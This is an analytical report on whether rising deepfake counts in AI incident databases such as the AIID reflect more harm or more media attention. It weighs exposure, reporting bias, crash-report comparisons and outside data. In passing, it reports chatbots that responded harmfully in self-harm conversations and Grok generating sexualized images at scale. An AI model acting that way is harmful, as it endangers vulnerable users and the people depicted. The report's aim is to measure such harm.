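These numbers give a rough idea of how many deepfakes the OECD's child safety theme could contain. AIM had about 14,500 entries in the spring of 2026, so the 1,143 child-related incidents were about 8% of it. If 34% of those incidents involved sexualization or exploitation, such cases made up less than 3% of AIM over all years. Even if they were all deepfakes filed under child safety, moving them to synthetic media would raise a 14% share to only about 17%. Most of the gap between AIM and the AIID must have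 other causes.

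## Whether the rising share reflects rising harm

One of the two main explanations for the rising share of incidents involving synthetic media is that cheap tools changed which harms occur. Booth notes that deepfake incidents multiplied as deepfakes became better and easier to make. Raza (2026), in *The Deepfakes We Missed*, argues that voice-clone scams were less common before consumer voice tools. Students also could not have made sexual deepfakes on the scale of South Korea's 2024 school scandal before they had access to image generators.

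The other explanation is that attention changed what reporters and editors record. A fake celebrity endorsement that might have been treated as ordinary fraud in 2018 is now recorded as an AI incident, and people who monitor the news for such incidents know to search for "deepfake". Atherton told Booth that the rise in incidents partly reflects increased media scrutiny.

### Harm per use, exposure and reporting propensity

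*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* separates three quantities that a raw count mixes together. Exposure is the number of opportunities for harm, which depends on how much people use a technology. Harm per use is how often such an opportunity ends in harm. Reporting propensity is the chance that a harmful event ends up in the database. The number of entries is the product of all three:

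entries = exposure × harm per use × reporting propensity

The same tenfold increase in deepfake entries could reflect different increases in total harm. If people make ten times as many deepfakes, and both the harm per deepfake and the proportion of harm that reporters cover stay the same, total harm rises tenfold. If people instead make five times as many and reporters cover twice the proportion, entries still rise tenfold, but total harm rises only fivefold.

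Growing press attention could have raised the deepfake share only if it grew faster for deepfakes than for other AI harms. If reporters became twice as likely to cover every kind of AI harm, all the counts would double and the shares would stay the same.

Total harm can also rise while a technology becomes safer per use. The same paper estimates that US users had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbots responded badly in about 2.4 million of the conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Bad responses therefore increased by two thirds, but their rate fell from 60% to 33%. These are rough estimates that apply OpenAI's figures to other companies' chatbots.

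Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for generative AI as a whole in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. From 2023 to 2025, AIID entries involving generative AI roughly doubled while business spending on access to AI models grew 25-fold, so entries per dollar fell by about 91%. They warn that incidents may attract less news coverage as AI becomes routine. Spending is also a poor measure of exposure to deepfakes, since scammers can use free software. Trout works for an AI insurance company.

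### Six stages on the way into a database

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* lists six stages that an event must pass to enter a database. The table applies them to two hypothetical cases.

| Stage | Celebrity deepfake in an investment ad | Biased résumé-screening tool |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: someone notices the harm | Victims lose money, and fans see the ad | Rejected applicants rarely learn why |
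| Attribution: someone recognizes AI's role | The celebrity denies making the video | Applicants may not know that software screened them |
| Recording: evidence survives | Viewers and fact-checkers save copies | The evidence sits in private company files |
| Disclosure: someone reports it | The celebrity wants to warn people | The employer and vendor have reasons to keep quiet |
| Capture: the database picks up the report | A search for "deepfake" finds it | It may appear only in a court filing or academic paper |
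| Scope: it fits the database's definition | There is a specific video of a named person | There may be a statistical pattern but no specific case |

The celebrity deepfake is more likely to pass every stage, though its advantage is probably smallest at attribution, because people can mistake ordinary editing for AI. Even small advantages compound over six stages. If the deepfake had an 80% chance of passing each stage and the screening tool had a 50% chance, about 26% of such deepfakes and 1.6% of the screening cases would reach the database, a 17-fold difference.

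A constant bias like this can exaggerate a rise but can't create one. Suppose there is one celebrity deepfake for every 100 screening cases in one year, and three for every 100 a few years later. The real share of deepfakes rises from about 1% to 3%. If a deepfake is 17 times as likely to be recorded as a screening case, the recorded share rises from about 14% to a third.

Attention alone can explain a rise only if an incident's chance of being reported has changed, and there is some evidence that it has. Abraham and colleagues found that deepfake incidents from before 2019 often came to light years later, whereas since 2021 the median delay has been one day. Reporters now seem to catch deepfakes as they happen, and many early ones probably never made the news.

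Other deepfakes are less likely to be reported. A fake nude of a student in a private group chat may never reach a reporter, and the victim has good reason not to publicize it.

### Checking the AIID against mandatory crash reports

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to compare the AIID with a more complete record. California requires every company that tests them on public roads to report collisions within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AIID's vehicle incidents month by month from January 2019 to February 2025. (The paper counts 85 shared months, although those dates span only 74.)

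The two series barely moved together, with a correlation of 0.123 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship). Shifting one series by up to six months, to allow for slow reporting, didn't produce a statistically significant correlation either. The team also used each source separately to sort the months into phases, such as "rapid expansion". The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance (kappa = 0.062).

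Vehicle incidents in the AIID track the collision reports poorly partly because there are so few of them. The AIID had at most four in any month and none in more than half of the months. Even a random sample of that size would track the collision reports poorly. If collisions averaged ten a month with a standard deviation of five, and the AIID captured a random 6% of them, the expected correlation between the two monthly counts would be only about 0.37.

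The result is a good reason not to read much into monthly changes in deepfake incidents, though it doesn't show that the long-term rise is an illusion. Deepfake incidents went from about one every four months before 2022 to 13 a month in 2025, a much larger change than any in the vehicle series. But no authority collects mandatory reports of deepfakes, so nobody can run the same test.

Crash reports also show how much a share depends on reporting rules. US federal regulators recorded 1,021 crashes involving automated driving systems in 2025, up from 537 in 2024, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*. That is more than twice the AIID's 2025 total for all AI incidents. Adding all of these crashes to the 346 incidents Cybernews counted that year would reduce the share of fake audio, video and images from 52% to about 13%. Most of the crashes caused property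 damage rather than injuries, and crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4.

### Adjusting deepfake counts for exposure and attention

Abraham and colleagues also tried to separate harm from exposure and attention in 296 deepfake incidents, with 1,114 reports, from March 2017 to September 2025. Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, so the team used stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, as a stand-in for exposure. A star works roughly like a bookmark. The team added up the stars of eight face-swapping and voice-cloning projects, giving older stars less weight, and measured attention by Google searches for "deepfake".

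A regression then predicted each month's incidents from the stars, the searches and a curved trend over time. The team treated the gap between actual and predicted incidents as excess risk and used an algorithm to look for lasting shifts in it. The main shift came in March 2022, and over the remaining 43 months the excess averaged 0.43 standard deviations above its long-term mean.

The 2022 date for the shift is doubtful. Abraham and colleagues link it to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion, but both appear to date from 2023. In their own list of tools, they credit Roop with triggering a "2023 viral explosion", so it can't have caused a shift in 2022. Other versions of the analysis put the shift in September 2021, February 2022 or January 2023. January 2023 fits the raw numbers best, since incidents rose from 0.7 a month in the preceding 15 months to 6.7 a month over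 the next two years.

The period before the shift also has only about 14 incidents in 60 months, so most months had none. The formula for excess risk uses the logarithm of the monthly count, which is undefined at zero, so the result depends on how the team handled those months.

Stars and searches are weak measures too. GitHub stars reflect programmers' interest, and people can make fake nudes with a phone app without ever visiting the site. Incidents were 88% higher when searches were one standard deviation higher, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.121). Harmful deepfakes also cause searches, as the fake images of Taylor Swift did in January 2024, so adjusting for searches can remove real harm as well as hype.

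Even the claim that risk stayed high depends on the settings. In the version with a shift in January 2023, excess risk for February to September 2025 was back near its average. Incidents had reached a record 13.2 a month by then, but GitHub stars had also grown a lot.

All versions show a lasting increase at some point, which is already visible in the raw counts. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that no adjustment can perfectly separate an increase in harm from an increase in people looking for it.

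### Incidents with thousands of victims

Counting each incident once can hide enormous differences in scale. By one estimate that Booth cites, Grok was producing 6,700 sexualized images an hour in the weeks after an update in late December 2025. At that rate, it would produce about 160,000 in a day. The AIID has one main entry for these images.

By contrast, the same roundup by Atherton lists five entries for separate scams that used fake versions of Elon Musk, including one in which a Florida couple lost $45,000. One entry covers a Waymo car that reportedly killed a cat, and another covers a case in Zacatecas, Mexico, in which someone reportedly made and sold AI-generated sexual images of at least 400 minors.

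*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* shows how uncertain the number of victims can be. An LLM found 12 AIID entries from 2025 about chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and estimated that they represented 10,014 to 110,025 cases. Nearly all of those cases come from two entries, one about an OpenAI statement on users with signs of suicidal thoughts and one about harmful chatbot personas. Six of the 12 entries concern individual people. For 21 entries about deepfake investment scams, the LLM estimated between 23 and 970,166 victims.

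Counting victims instead of entries wouldn't necessarily raise the synthetic media share. A screening tool that wrongly rejected thousands of applicants would also count as one entry. The share would depend mostly on a few huge incidents whose victims nobody has counted accurately.

### Evidence from outside the databases

Two of the best available sources that don't rely on the press also show growth, which suggests that press attention doesn't explain the whole rise. Both sources have biases of their own, though.

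The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center collects complaints directly from the public. It received about 73,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2025, up from about 48,000 in 2024, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*. Losses rose from $6.57 billion to $8.65 billion. About 4,400 of the 2025 complaints, or 6%, mentioned AI, with losses of $632 million.

The FBI's earlier annual reports had no dedicated section on AI, so these figures don't establish a trend in AI fraud. Victims may not realize that a face or voice was fake, or may mistake a human impostor for AI. Most never complain. Surveys from 2005 to 2017 suggest that only about 4.8% of mass-market fraud victims contact a government agency or a Better Business Bureau. Even so, there were about 200 complaints for each of the 21 AIID entries on deepfake investment scams.

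Raza reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse imagery from the internet, counted 13 AI-generated videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. Its analysts assess the material themselves, so the count doesn't depend on news coverage, though it does depend on where they look and what people send them. It also measures videos rather than victims, and one offender could produce hundreds. But better searching alone is unlikely to explain a 260-fold increase.

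Raza mainly argues that researchers prepared for the wrong deepfakes. Of 389 papers on detecting a specific threat, 276 dealt with videos of public figures and only one with sexual images made by peers. Yet no fake video demonstrably changed a national election result in 2024, while sexual deepfakes and voice-clone scams did widespread harm. Raza thinks researchers followed media attention, since a fake video of a politician gets far more coverage than a typical scam or fake nude.

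The databases probably have the same bias, since they rely largely on news coverage. But Raza's evidence isn't fully independent, because the AIID is one of its sources. Some of the numbers are also uncertain. Raza puts the victims of the South Korean school scandal in the thousands, but the headline of an article in the paper's bibliography gives the education ministry's count for the year as 799 students and 31 teachers.

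Harm from deepfakes has almost certainly grown. Its share of all AI harm has grown only if it rose faster than other kinds of harm, and there are few outside counts of those to compare it with. Federal crash reports nearly doubled from 2024 to 2025. The American Civil Liberties Union documented two wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition in each year from 2022 to 2024, far too few to reveal a trend.

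### How a blog post became a study

On February 2, 2026, Atherton published a blog post about 108 entries that the AIID had recently added. One section, headed "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model", described recurring types of scam and compared them to an industrial operation, but didn't measure how common they were. Four days later, the Guardian ran the headline "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds", as Abraham and colleagues recount. The Irish Examiner's *AI experts say deepfakes now at 'industrial' scale* described the post as an analysis. TechCentral.ie's *Deepfake fraud is increasingly widespread, according to study* (2026) also called it a study.

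Tallant, a software executive, went further in the column *The era of 'seeing is believing' is over*, citing the 108 entries as evidence of the growing threat from AI scams and describing them as new issues from November 2025 to January 2026. Editors added the entries in those months, but 45 of the incidents happened earlier, one of them in 2020, according to the dates in Atherton's list. Many of the entries had nothing to do with scams, such as one about a prank order for 18,000 cups of water at a Taco Bell drive-through.

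Coverage like this can also raise future incident counts. People who have read about industrial-scale deepfake fraud are more likely to suspect AI in the next scam they see, and reporters are more likely to write about it.

### What reporting laws will capture

Mandatory reports would help check the databases, but current AI laws will provide little information about deepfakes. The EU's AI Act sets out reporting duties for serious incidents involving high-risk systems (such as hiring tools) and the most capable general-purpose models. The reports go to national authorities or the EU's AI Office, which don't have to combine or publish them.

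California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies only to a handful of leading developers and covers catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over AI. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, which takes effect in 2027, is similarly narrow. Neither law requires public disclosure, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*.

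A deepfake scam made with an unknown tool will usually go unreported under all three laws, because no company can be linked to it. Grok's developer is known, but the sexualized images Grok made don't clearly fit California's categories, and the EU's definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms most people would consider serious. For harms as common as sexual deepfakes, the same paper recommends surveys and platform data instead of incident reports.

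The EU rules suit a biased hiring tool better than a deepfake. If authorities published the reports made under those rules and the databases included them, the synthetic media share would fall even if deepfakes did as much harm as before.
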